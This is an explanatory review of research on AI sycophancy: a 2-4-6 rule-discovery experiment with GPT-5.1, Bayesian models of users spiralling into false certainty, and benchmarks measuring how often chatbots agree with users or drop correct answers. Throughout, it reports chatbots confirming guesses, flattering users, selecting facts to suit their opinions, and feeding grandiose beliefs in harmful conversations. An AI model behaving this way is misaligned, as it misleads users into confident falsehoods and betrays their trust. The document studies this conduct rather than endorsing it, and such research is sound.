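Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "three even numbers" and had the AI choose the sets, so participants couldn't run their own tests. Klayman and Ha had noted that under this rule, someone who believes in "increasing by 2" can disprove her guess with a positive test, for instance by proposing 1-3-5 and learning that it doesn't fit. She can't do this when the AI supplies only sets that fit both her guess and the rule.

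### What 557 people did

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and had them talk to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI chatbot, for three rounds. In each round, participants saw a set of three numbers, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, so the AI supplied only two more sets before the final guess. A guess counted as correct only if it required even numbers and nothing else. They assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot.

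| Version | What the chatbot did | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed sets of even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Chose sets that fitted the rule but not the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant, with no instruction about which sets to show | 11.8% | – |
| Confirming | Chose sets that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
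| Default | Ran the task with no instruction about which sets to show | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The agreeable group's change in confidence was between the extremes. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points for those with the confirming chatbot and dropped by 15.8 points for those with the disconfirming one.

The most striking result is that people who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). This comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths had preregistered a different prediction, that confirming sets would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones. The difference was 5.7 points in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. People who used the default chatbot also found the rule less often than those who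 used the disconfirming one, though this difference was only just significant on a one-sided test.

Batista and Griffiths also describe the default chatbot as indistinguishable from the one they told to confirm guesses, but a fairly large difference could have passed their tests. They tested whether the two discovery rates were within 11.9 percentage points of each other, a wide margin for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%. Their margin for confidence was 11.3 points, more than either group gained. The results are still consistent with the default chatbot acting like a confirming one.

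In the random group, 16.1% of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because watching their guesses fail discouraged them. These dropouts can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without an answer, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 24%. Even if those who gave no final rating had not changed their confidence at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

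### How closely people matched the model

Confidence changed in the direction the model predicts, but by much less than an ideal user's would. Suppose an ideal user considers only numbers from 1 to 100 and thinks the AI picks at random from all the sets that fit the rule. There are 125,000 sets of three even numbers, and 48 of them go up in twos. If she sees 8-10-12, that set is about 2,600 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the true one, so this single example should leave her almost certain of the wrong answer. Participants with the confirming chatbot saw two examples, and their confidence rose by 9.5 points.

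The confirming group had limited room to gain more. The random group fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have started at an average of 56.8 or higher. Because assignment to chatbots was random, the confirming group presumably started at a similar level and could gain at most about 43 points. Participants may also have doubted that the sets were random draws from the rule, in which case 8-10-12 would have been much weaker evidence.

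The random group's results differ more sharply from the model's predictions. Impartial examples should lead an ideal user to the truth and make her confident of it, but seven in ten of these participants never found the rule, and the group's confidence fell sharply. This is probably because the ideal user starts with the true hypothesis on her list, whereas a person has to think of it. She can learn from an example that her guess is wrong without learning what to replace it with. Losing confidence was an improvement for those who were still wrong, whereas most people who talked to the default chatbot became more confident.

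The examples in the experiment also differed from those in the model. An AI that sampled purely from the guess "increasing by 2" would sometimes offer 1-3-5, which breaks the real rule. The confirming chatbot had instructions never to do this, so every set it showed was a true example. Participants grew surer of a rule that was too narrow, but as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, they weren't losing touch with reality. The experiment therefore tests the effect of selecting true examples to suit a guess, but not the effect of inventing false ones.

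### Why random examples taught more than counterexamples

It seems odd that random sets worked better than sets chosen to prove the participant wrong. A true example that contradicts her guess refutes it no matter why the AI chose it, so the disconfirming chatbot should have been efficient for teaching. With around a hundred people in each group, chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap.

The best explanation is probably how many other rules each example failed to rule out. For someone who guesses "increases by 2", Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as a typical disconfirming set. It refutes her guess, but the numbers still increase by equal steps. She can change her guess to "even numbers going up by equal steps" and feel that she has learned something. Wason's students revised their guesses in the same way. One began with adding two each time, then tried a middle number that is the average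 of the other two, then equal differences, then adding the same number each time, and only then any three numbers in order. Even after Wason told his students that a rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they tried still fitted it.

A random set such as 84-12-40 doesn't leave that option. It isn't increasing or evenly spaced, and it shares little with 2-4-6 except that the numbers are even. If each number is drawn at random from the even numbers up to 100, there is only about a 2.5% chance that two sets in a row will both be increasing. Nearly everyone in the random group would then have seen at least one set that ruled out every rule about increasing numbers, whatever they were guessing at the time. The disconfirming chatbot still based its sets on the participant's guess, so it may have kept her attention on small variations of that guess.

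Branchini and colleagues describe other experiments on the 2-4-6 task, in which Maggie Gale and Linden Ball gave people one example that fit the rule "increasing numbers" and one that did not. About 75% succeeded when the example that broke the rule was 6-4-2, but only about 34% did when it was 9-8-1, which differs from 2-4-6 in several ways at once. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, despite appearing to contradict it, because examples that fit a rule and examples that break it provide different information. An example that breaks the rule is most useful when it differs in only one respect, since that respect must be what matters. If an example fits, none of its differences can matter, so it is most useful when only one respect stays the same.

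The experiment can't settle this because the two chatbots also differed in other ways. The random sets came from a prepared list, whereas GPT-5.1 had to interpret each guess and generate a suitable counterexample on the spot, and it may sometimes have failed.

### Why a chatbot might do this by default

The default chatbot had no instructions to confirm users' guesses, and Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons why it did. It may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, learned in training that people rate agreement more highly, or favoured continuations that fit what the user had just said. Of the people who used the agreeable chatbot, which was explicitly instructed to flatter, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the default. The difference is only about six people, but it doesn't support the idea that praise kept people from finding the rule.

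A chatbot might also choose confirming examples because that is how it tests its own ideas. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's task, and all of them proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that broke it. If the default chatbot chose its examples for this reason, it need not have been trying to please anyone, and its behaviour would be sycophantic only in its effects, unlike that of an AI that picks whichever reply the user would like best.

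The result for GPT-5.1 may not apply to its successors. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, had twelve models work out a hidden category, such as "animal", from three examples that all belonged to a narrower category. Models without extended reasoning chose confirming tests 66% to 82% of the time, but GPT-5.2-Chat did so only 27% of the time, and it had the highest success rate. However, the models were finding a rule for themselves, and a model that tries to disprove its own guesses may still give a user examples that fit the user's guess.

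It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond number puzzles. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, and nobody had any stake in whether the rule was "even numbers". Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs because these are harder to shift, or stronger because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects. Extra confidence also does not always come with worse answers. In the experiments of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain but not less accurate on tasks that had a correct answer.

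## Answers chosen to please: how a Bayesian user becomes certain of a falsehood

The AI in Batista and Griffiths's model gave examples typical of the user's guess, whether or not those examples supported the guess. Chandra and colleagues instead model a chatbot that sometimes picks whichever reply most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. The user starts without leaning either way and updates by Bayes' rule. If the chatbot chooses every reply this way, the user has an even chance of becoming almost certain of something false.

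### One round of conversation

The user is trying to settle a yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model the truth is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, with a probability equal to her belief in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and voices the opposite worry 30% of the time.
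2. The chatbot privately looks at two new facts. These could be the day's headlines, such as whether a study found a link between vaccines and autism, and whether a child reacted badly to a flu shot. Each fact independently points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of the facts. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, which means that it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim would most raise her confidence in the opinion she stated, even if the claim is false.
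4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot has no information about whether vaccines are safe, and it has no goal of convincing her either way. If she changes her mind, it supports her new opinion just as readily.

The user in the basic version is naive and assumes that every reply is impartial. A report that favours safety has probability 0.6 if vaccines are safe and 0.4 if they are dangerous, so she multiplies her odds on safety by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. When a report favours danger, she divides those odds by 1.5.

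Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence in the false claim. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim at any point.

### What the simulations found

Almost nobody spiralled with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with π, was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and reached half of all users at π = 1. Users tended to split into those who quickly became sure of the truth and those who quickly became just as sure of the falsehood. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50-round conversations and found that 44.5% of naive users spiralled at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

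A chatbot that makes things up might mislead people even if it didn't flatter them. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues simulated a second chatbot that made a random claim with probability π, regardless of what the user had said. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. Both chatbots ignored the facts equally often, so the difference must come from the link between the user's opinion and the reply. This is their main evidence that sycophancy causes spirals in the model.

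### Why false certainty can sustain itself

Chandra and colleagues give simulation results without a derivation. The calculations below use the same settings and explain where those results come from, but they are not from the paper.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so her belief depends only on how many more replies have pointed one way than the other. Eleven more replies for the falsehood than for the truth bring her odds on the falsehood to about 86:1, just short of 99%. A twelfth brings them to about 130:1, past 99%.

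Let p be her current belief in the truth. A sycophantic reply points towards the truth if that is the opinion she has just stated, which happens with probability p. An impartial reply does so with probability 0.6. The chance that the next reply moves her towards the truth is therefore

πp + 0.6(1 − π)

With an impartial chatbot, this probability is always 0.6. Her chance of ever falling twelve replies behind is (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, which is why the rate at π = 0 is not quite zero. With the chatbot that makes random claims, the 0.6 becomes 0.6 − 0.1π, which never drops below one half. This slows her learning and leaves her more exposed to bad luck. If all the chatbot's replies are random, about 23% of users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, but the replies have no tendency to keep them there.

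With the sycophantic chatbot, the chance of a step towards the truth depends on what the user already believes. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, p is close to zero and only impartial replies can correct her, so the chance falls to 0.6(1 − π). If π is greater than 1/6, this is less than one half, so on average she will hear more that supports the falsehood than contradicts it, and she may never return to believing the truth.

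When π is below 1/6, even a user who is certain of the falsehood gets more replies that favour the truth than the falsehood. At π = 0.1, 54% of the replies she gets favour the truth. Some users still pass 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds because of an unlucky run of replies, but they would drift back to 50% after about 120 more rounds.

Above 1/6 there is a tipping point, where the next reply is equally likely to go either way. Setting the expression above to one half gives

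p = 0.6 − 0.1/π

At π = 0.8 the tipping point is 0.475. A user who starts with 50% confidence in the truth is just above it, and her first reply has a 52% chance of favouring the truth. But one reply favouring the falsehood lowers her confidence in the truth to 40%, and the next reply then has only a 44% chance of favouring the truth. If the conversation continues indefinitely, about 44% of users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, which agrees well with Konigsberg's simulation.

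When every reply is sycophantic, the tipping point is exactly 50%, and by symmetry half of all users end up on each side. Chandra and colleagues' claim that the side depends on the opinion the user first expressed is only roughly right, because the user states an opinion again in every round and can switch. About 74% of those who begin by expressing the falsehood end up certain of it. The rest switch early enough that the chatbot's sycophantic replies lead them to the truth.

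### Where the user starts

The figure of one half depends on the user starting out 50% sure of the truth. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals at every value of π without changing the pattern. At π = 0.8, the chance of ever spiralling is about 10% for a user who starts out 69% sure, about 1 in 600 for one who starts at 88%, and less than one in a million for one who starts at 99%.

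This limits what the model can explain. It shows how a chatbot could turn real doubt about vaccines into certainty. But few people think it's as likely as not that they are trapped in a simulation, and the model doesn't explain how someone like Eugene Torres would get from near-zero belief to the tipping point. Something else would have to make the idea seem plausible first, such as an unusually persuasive argument or the person's state of mind.

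The threshold also depends on the strength of the evidence. Chandra and colleagues say that they chose their settings arbitrarily, but meant them to be plausible. If each fact points towards the truth with probability q instead of 0.6, false certainty sustains itself once π exceeds 1 − 1/(2q). For q = 0.8 the threshold is 3/8, more than twice the 1/6 for q = 0.6. But it never rises above one half, however clear the evidence is, because a chatbot that flatters the user in most of its replies can always give more support to the false belief than to the truth.

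### A chatbot that only tells the truth

Because it may not seem surprising that a chatbot can mislead someone by inventing facts, Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophant that never states a falsehood. It looks at the same two facts and reports the one that better supports the user's opinion. If both go against her, it must still report one of them. The researchers liken this sycophant to a chatbot that looks up and cites its sources but whose developer has still trained it to win approval.

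This reduced spirals considerably, and there was some reason to expect it to work, since the user eventually sees many true facts. However, the rate of spirals still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

Suppose the user says vaccines are dangerous. The truthful sycophant has to contradict her only if both facts favour safety, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it can support her false opinion 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it can support her 84% of the time. For a user already certain of the falsehood, the chance of a step towards the truth is 0.36π + 0.6(1 − π), which is below one half when π exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. For a chatbot that can invent facts, the threshold is 17%.

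The table compares the two chatbots under the published settings. A user whose belief in the truth is below the tipping point is more likely to move towards the falsehood than away from it. The chances of a spiral are for a conversation that never ends. They would be somewhat smaller after 100 rounds, mainly at the lower rates.

| Sycophancy rate π | Tipping point, may invent facts | Chance of a spiral, may invent facts | Tipping point, true facts only | Chance of a spiral, true facts only |
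|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9% | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 47.5% | 44% | 24% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot only two facts per round to simplify the simulation, which may make truthfulness look more protective than it is. With three facts to choose from, false certainty sustains itself once π exceeds 26%. The threshold falls to 19% with five facts and 17% with ten, almost the same as for a chatbot that can invent facts. A chatbot with enough facts nearly always has one that suits the user and doesn't need to invent any, and a subject like vaccine safety offers far more than ten.

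True facts alone can mislead the naive user because she treats a fact the chatbot picked for her as if it had come up at random. Suppose she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, and a chatbot with π = 1 replies 100 times, choosing from two facts each time. She can expect about 64 replies that support her and 36 that don't. She treats them all as equally strong, so the 28 extra replies for danger bring her to odds of about 85,000:1 that vaccines are dangerous.

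But a supporting reply means only that at least one of the two facts supported her belief, so its likelihood ratio is 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3, in favor of that belief. A reply against her belief means that both facts were against it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25 in the other direction. Someone who knew how the chatbot picked its replies would combine these ratios across the same 100 replies and conclude that vaccines are safe, at odds of about 130,000:1.

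The quality of the evidence also affects the danger from a truthful sycophant more than the danger from an inventive one. If each fact favours the truth with probability 0.8, two facts will both favour it 64% of the time, so a chatbot choosing between two facts can't sustain false certainty even at π = 1. It would need at least four to choose from. Chandra and colleagues say their qualitative results don't depend strongly on the settings, and the rate of spirals still rises with sycophancy here, from 0.4% to 1.7%. But the users who spiral here would recover if they kept talking, whereas many under the original settings would not.

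### Pleasing the user and sampling from her guess

Batista and Griffiths have their AI sample from the user's guess, which has milder effects than trying to please her. If the facts favour the correct answer 60% of the time, such an AI would support her stated opinion in 60% of its replies. An AI that tries to please her, and can invent facts, supports it every time.

As a result, flattery shifts the user's average belief, while sampling does not. If she is 80% sure of a false claim, one reply chosen to please her raises her confidence to 83% on average. The gap grows as the conversation continues. A user who starts out 77% sure of a falsehood has a 77% chance of ending up certain of it under sampling and a 97% chance under constant flattery.

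If the AI is impartial the rest of the time, sampling sustains false certainty only when it accounts for more than half of the replies. For the truthful sycophant with two facts, the threshold is only 42%. Selecting true facts is, oddly, worse than making up examples by sampling, because the selected facts support a false opinion 64% of the time and the sampled examples only 60%.

The user has a better chance of noticing flattery than of noticing sampling. A naive user who is certain of a falsehood still expects about 40% of impartial replies to contradict her belief, but a chatbot with π = 1 that can invent facts never gives her one that does. Under her assumptions, the probability of twenty supporting replies in a row is less than 1 in 25,000. She learns nothing from this only because she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

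### Extensions and criticisms

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also derives a tipping point, but from a different model. The model treats the user's log-odds as changing continuously and represents sycophancy by a feedback strength *a*, which is how strongly the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. A user with no initial tilt switches between the two views at a rate *r* in either direction. As long as *a* is less than 2*r*, her only stable state is to be undecided. Above 2*r*, she has two stable states, one on each side, and a small push determines which one she ends up in. The model represents a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts by letting the evidence it supplies follow her belief, which adds to the feedback.

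Their user isn't really Bayesian, because her belief drifts back towards a resting level even if she hears nothing new. So their result suggests that tipping points don't depend on the details of Chandra's model, but it is little help in locating a Bayesian's tipping point. They also don't estimate *a* or *r* for real people.

Gallacher has proposed another extension, summarised in *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction. The original model keeps π fixed. If pleasing the user makes the chatbot more sycophantic, π could start below the threshold of 1/6 and later cross it.

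Konigsberg also models how the false belief spreads from the user to a friend. After 50 rounds with the chatbot, the user has a ten-round conversation with the friend, who assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. If the chatbot was fully sycophantic and could invent facts, the friend ends up on average 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial. If the chatbot could only select true facts, the difference is 1.6 points. In this part of the model, the user makes up ten observations that fit her current belief, and the friend counts each as separate evidence. This is double counting because all ten come from a single belief. A friend who realised that would be less influenced by them.

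The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result, because Chandra and colleagues ran simulations and proved no theorem. Their model reduces the conversation to a yes-or-no question and an idealised user, so it doesn't show how often real spirals happen. It also assumes that the facts are new and independent in every round. In a real conversation the chatbot would soon start repeating itself, and a user who noticed would have fewer than 100 pieces of evidence to be misled by.

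### How often chatbots answer to please

Whether the model applies to real chatbots depends a lot on π. Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70%, which would be far above the threshold. They base this on *SycEval* (2025), in which Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The chatbots changed their answer to agree with the user in 58.2% of cases.

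Most of these changes were improvements. Chatbots switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 43.5% of all cases, and from right to wrong in 14.7%. When a chatbot had answered wrongly, the rebuttal gave it the right answer, so a chatbot that accepted the correction may have been flattering the user or may have recognised its mistake. The shifts from right to wrong are much clearer evidence of sycophancy.

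However, 14.7% is too low as an estimate of π, because a chatbot can only abandon a right answer if its first answer was right. At least 43.5% of the first answers were wrong, so at most 56.5% were right, and the chatbots must have abandoned at least 26% of those. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated the test on three small open models and found that the finished versions abandoned between 43% and 68% of their right answers. They also question the usual explanation, which Chandra and colleagues share, that sycophancy comes from training on human feedback. On all three sycophancy tests they used, the models had already reached at least 92% of their final sycophancy score before developers trained them on human preferences.

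These tests still don't quite measure π. In the model, when the chatbot can invent facts, the probability that its reply supports a given side changes by exactly π if the user states the opposite opinion and everything else stays the same. A test should therefore vary only the user's opinion and compare the replies. Counting changed answers isn't enough, because chatbots also change their answers for other reasons. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user asserted something false, the models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgements.

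Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, come closer to measuring π. They had eleven frontier models judge whether an action in a short story was wrong, replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user disagreed, and compared the verdicts. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the chance that a model changed its verdict rose by between 0 percentage points, for Claude Opus 5, and 38, for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, that chance changed by less than 5 points when the user mildly challenged the verdict without offering one of her own. The user in Chandra's model states opinions, so the 38-point figure is more relevant.

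Huang and Zhang's results also suggest that a chatbot doesn't have a single sycophancy rate. The effect of the user's opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts varied between attempts than on stories where they didn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 17.5 points on stories where it was consistent and 92 points on the ten where it was least consistent. These were moral judgements with no agreed right answer, so moving towards the user's opinion didn't necessarily mean moving away from the truth.

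Uncertainty matters in a similar way when a chatbot shifts its confidence towards the user's without changing sides. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures, in log-odds, how far the confidence a model expresses moves with the user's. The score is 0 if the model's confidence doesn't follow the user's and 100 if it moves as far as hers does. For current flagship models in ordinary conversation, scores ranged from about 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7. Scores were higher, from 17 to 70, when the user assigned a task that took a claim for granted.

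The score is a slope, so it can't replace π, which is a probability, but a similar calculation shows what effect it could have. Suppose a naive user treats the confidence the chatbot expresses in each reply as new evidence and adds its log-odds to her own. If a chatbot with a score of 28 would tell a neutral user that the truth is 80% likely, it will support her false belief only when she is already more than 99% sure of it (odds of about 140:1). If it would tell a neutral user 55%, it will support her false belief once she is about 67% sure. This assumes that the slope, which Botas and colleagues measured on single replies, stays the same at every level of confidence and throughout a conversation.

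Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to give in. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in scenes where a user spent four turns insisting on a false claim or demanding an improper document or praise for a bad plan. The models gave in at some point in 22% of conversations in the first set of scenes and 34% in the second, and newer models gave in less often. If all four replies had the same independent chance of giving in, that chance would be about 6% in the first set and 10% in the second, below the threshold of 1/6. But the pressure increased with each turn, so the later replies probably gave in more often than the earlier ones. Rates also differed widely between companies. In the second set, Anthropic's models gave in in 7% of conversations and Meta's in 58%, which under the same assumption would be about 20% per reply for Meta.

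Overall averages may also understate the risk for the people most likely to spiral. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and Willison (2026) quotes its finding that 9% of them contained sycophantic behaviour. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These percentages are shares of whole conversations, so the rate per reply could be much lower.

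The rate seems to have been far higher in conversations that went wrong. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which covers users who reported psychological harm, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Telling someone that her idea is worth billions differs from choosing evidence to suit her, and researchers picked these conversations because they had ended badly. But the model is meant to explain such conversations, and a rate averaged over medical questions and arithmetic may have little bearing on them.

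## Users who know the AI may be flattering them

A user who suspects the AI of flattery has to judge both whether a claim is true and how much the AI tends to flatter. Her only evidence about the flattery is the AI's replies, which she is also using to judge the claim. The more flattery she suspects, the less an agreeable reply should change her belief in the claim.

### What agreement reveals about its source

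Suppose a user is 90% sure of a claim, and a partner agrees with it. Beforehand, she thought he was equally likely to be an expert (who is right 90% of the time), a guesser (who tosses a coin) or a yes-man (who agrees with everything). An expert would agree if they were both right or both wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A guesser would agree half the time and a yes-man always. Dividing each probability by their total, 2.32, gives a 35% chance that he is an expert, 22% that he is a guesser and 43% that he is a yes-man.

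Her confidence in the claim also rises, but only from 90% to 93%. Averaged over the three types, the partner endorses a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.53, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Agreement from a known expert would have raised her confidence to almost 99%.

If he had disagreed, she could have ruled out that he was a yes-man, but she would have concluded that he was probably guessing. The chance that he is an expert would have fallen from 33% to 26%, and her confidence in the claim only to 79%. She would think less of a partner who contradicted her, even though she reasons correctly, because she is already confident in the claim. If she were 50% sure, an expert and a guesser would each agree with her half the time, so agreement wouldn't help her tell them apart.

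Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, based a theory of slanted news on this inference. Consumers who can't observe a news outlet's quality rate it more highly when its reports match what they expected, so outlets slant their reports towards customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality. This can happen even when it leaves everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant where customers get independent evidence of what was true. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings may face a similar incentive, which would be strongest on subjects where users rarely find out whether the chatbot was right. Anthropic found that Claude flattered people most in conversations about spirituality and relationships, which is consistent with such an incentive but has other possible explanations.

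The more often a user's partner agrees with her, the more it matters whether she has considered that the partner may be a yes-man. In the table, her partner agrees with her on several separate claims, and she is 90% sure of each.

| Claims he has agreed with | Chance he is an expert, if she considers only experts and guessers | Chance he is an expert, if he could also be a yes-man |
|---|---|---|
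| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 12% |

Suppose a user knows that an AI may be flattering her, and that a real expert would disagree with her about one time in five. Ten agreements in a row should then make her suspicious. A user who has never considered flattery would see the same ten agreements as near-proof that the AI is an expert.

Experiments on trust give mixed evidence about which user people resemble. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had nearly 400 people use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. People trusted the version instructed to put accuracy first less than the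 default, but they didn't trust the openly flattering versions more than the default. On one benchmark, the default already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the most flattering one. Perhaps the extra agreement started to look suspicious, or perhaps the default was already as agreeable as anyone wanted.

### Four levels of reasoning

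Chandra and colleagues give their informed user a more precise version of the same problem. They build her up in four levels:

- Level 0 is the impartial chatbot, which picks a fact at random and reports it.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who assumes that she is talking to level 0.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which with probability π picks the reply that would most please a level-1 user.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who knows exactly how level 2 works but doesn't know π.

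The informed user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and π together. The chatbot keeps choosing replies as if she were naive.

The calculations in this part use Chandra and colleagues' settings but are not from their paper. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that can invent facts that vaccines are dangerous, and π is the probability that the chatbot flatters her. It agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4π if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 + 0.6π if they are safe. The likelihood ratio of its agreement falls from 1.5 when π is 0 to 1 when π is 1. As with the yes-man who sometimes judges honestly, a contradiction has the same likelihood ratio for any π below 1, here 1.5 in favor of vaccines being safe.

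Averaged over her initial uncertainty about π, the first agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.7. It raises her belief from 50% to 53% and her estimate of π from 50% to 56%. A contradiction would have lowered her belief to 40% and her estimate of π to 33%.

### Why moderate flattery misleads her most

The informed user spiralled far less often than the naive user at every level of sycophancy (π). On average, she learned roughly what π was. When it was high, she discounted the replies and stayed near 50%, and when it was low, she learned the truth. But for π between 0.1 and 0.5, catastrophic spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Their rate declined from π = 0.6 upwards, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to heavy flattery being easy to detect.

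If an informed user gets twelve reports in a row that vaccines are dangerous, for example, how much they shift her belief depends on what she said before each one.

| Who hears the twelve reports | Odds on "dangerous" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | 130:1 | 99% |
| Informed user who said "dangerous" every time | 1.5:1 | 60% |
| Informed user who said "dangerous" eight times and "safe" four times | 26:1 | 96% |

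In the second row, the chatbot has only agreed with her, and the longer this goes on, the surer she becomes that it is flattering her. Her odds would never pass 1.5 to 1, however many times it agreed. In the third row, the chatbot has contradicted her four times, which a pure flatterer would never do. The contradictions are strong evidence in themselves and also make the eight agreements more credible.

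When every reply is sycophantic, the informed user can't spiral, and her belief stays between 40% and 60%. A chatbot with π = 0.3 is more dangerous to her because most of its replies are honest. If several honest reports happen to point the wrong way early on, they move her towards the falsehood and convince her that the chatbot isn't sycophantic. She then states the false opinion more often and gives too much weight to the flattery that follows.

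Chandra and colleagues also paired the informed user with a chatbot that makes random claims. It generally caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot, but more when π was 0.8 or higher. The user can detect frequent flattery because the replies match what she says, but random claims leave no such pattern, and she gets too few honest replies to check them against.

### Selected truths are harder to detect

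Limiting the sycophant to true facts helped the naive user a great deal, but the truthful sycophant misled the informed user more than the one that could invent facts did. Its rate of spirals with the informed user was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth leaves weaker statistical evidence of sycophancy.

A user can look for flattery in how often a chatbot agrees with her. If she voices each opinion half the time, an impartial chatbot agrees with her in 50% of its replies. One that always flatters her agrees in 100% if it can invent facts, but in only 74% if it must choose between two true facts, because sometimes both go against her. For the same confidence, she would need about six times as many replies to detect the truthful flatterer as to detect the one that invents facts.

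A second reason seems to be that a truthful sycophant's agreement is still evidence after the user detects the flattery. Even when π is 1, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.31. If a chatbot that she knows to be truthful agrees twelve times in a row that vaccines are dangerous, her odds that they are dangerous rise to 34:1, or 97%. With a chatbot that could invent facts, her confidence would have stopped at 60%. After sixteen agreements she passes 99%. She is updating correctly, since such a run would be very unusual if vaccines were safe. But unusual runs sometimes happen, and a truthful sycophant makes this kind more likely.

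### A ceiling of 1 in 99

Chandra and colleagues show the informed user's spiral rates only in a graph, but her own assumptions put a limit on them. Suppose her model of the chatbot is right, and π really does vary across chatbots as she expects. Then her confidence is accurate: among all the conversations in which she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, they are dangerous at least 99% of the time. It follows that

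P(she reaches 99% and they are safe) ≤ (1/99) × P(she reaches 99% and they are dangerous)

The last probability is at most 50%, her prior that vaccines are dangerous. Dividing both sides by 50%, her prior that they are safe, shows that if vaccines are safe, the chance that she ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, or about 1%.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which says that a martingale that never goes below zero has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching *c* times its starting value. If vaccines are safe, the informed user's odds on danger are such a martingale under her own model. They start at 1, and 99% confidence means odds of 99, so the chance that she ever becomes 99% confident of danger is at most 1/99.

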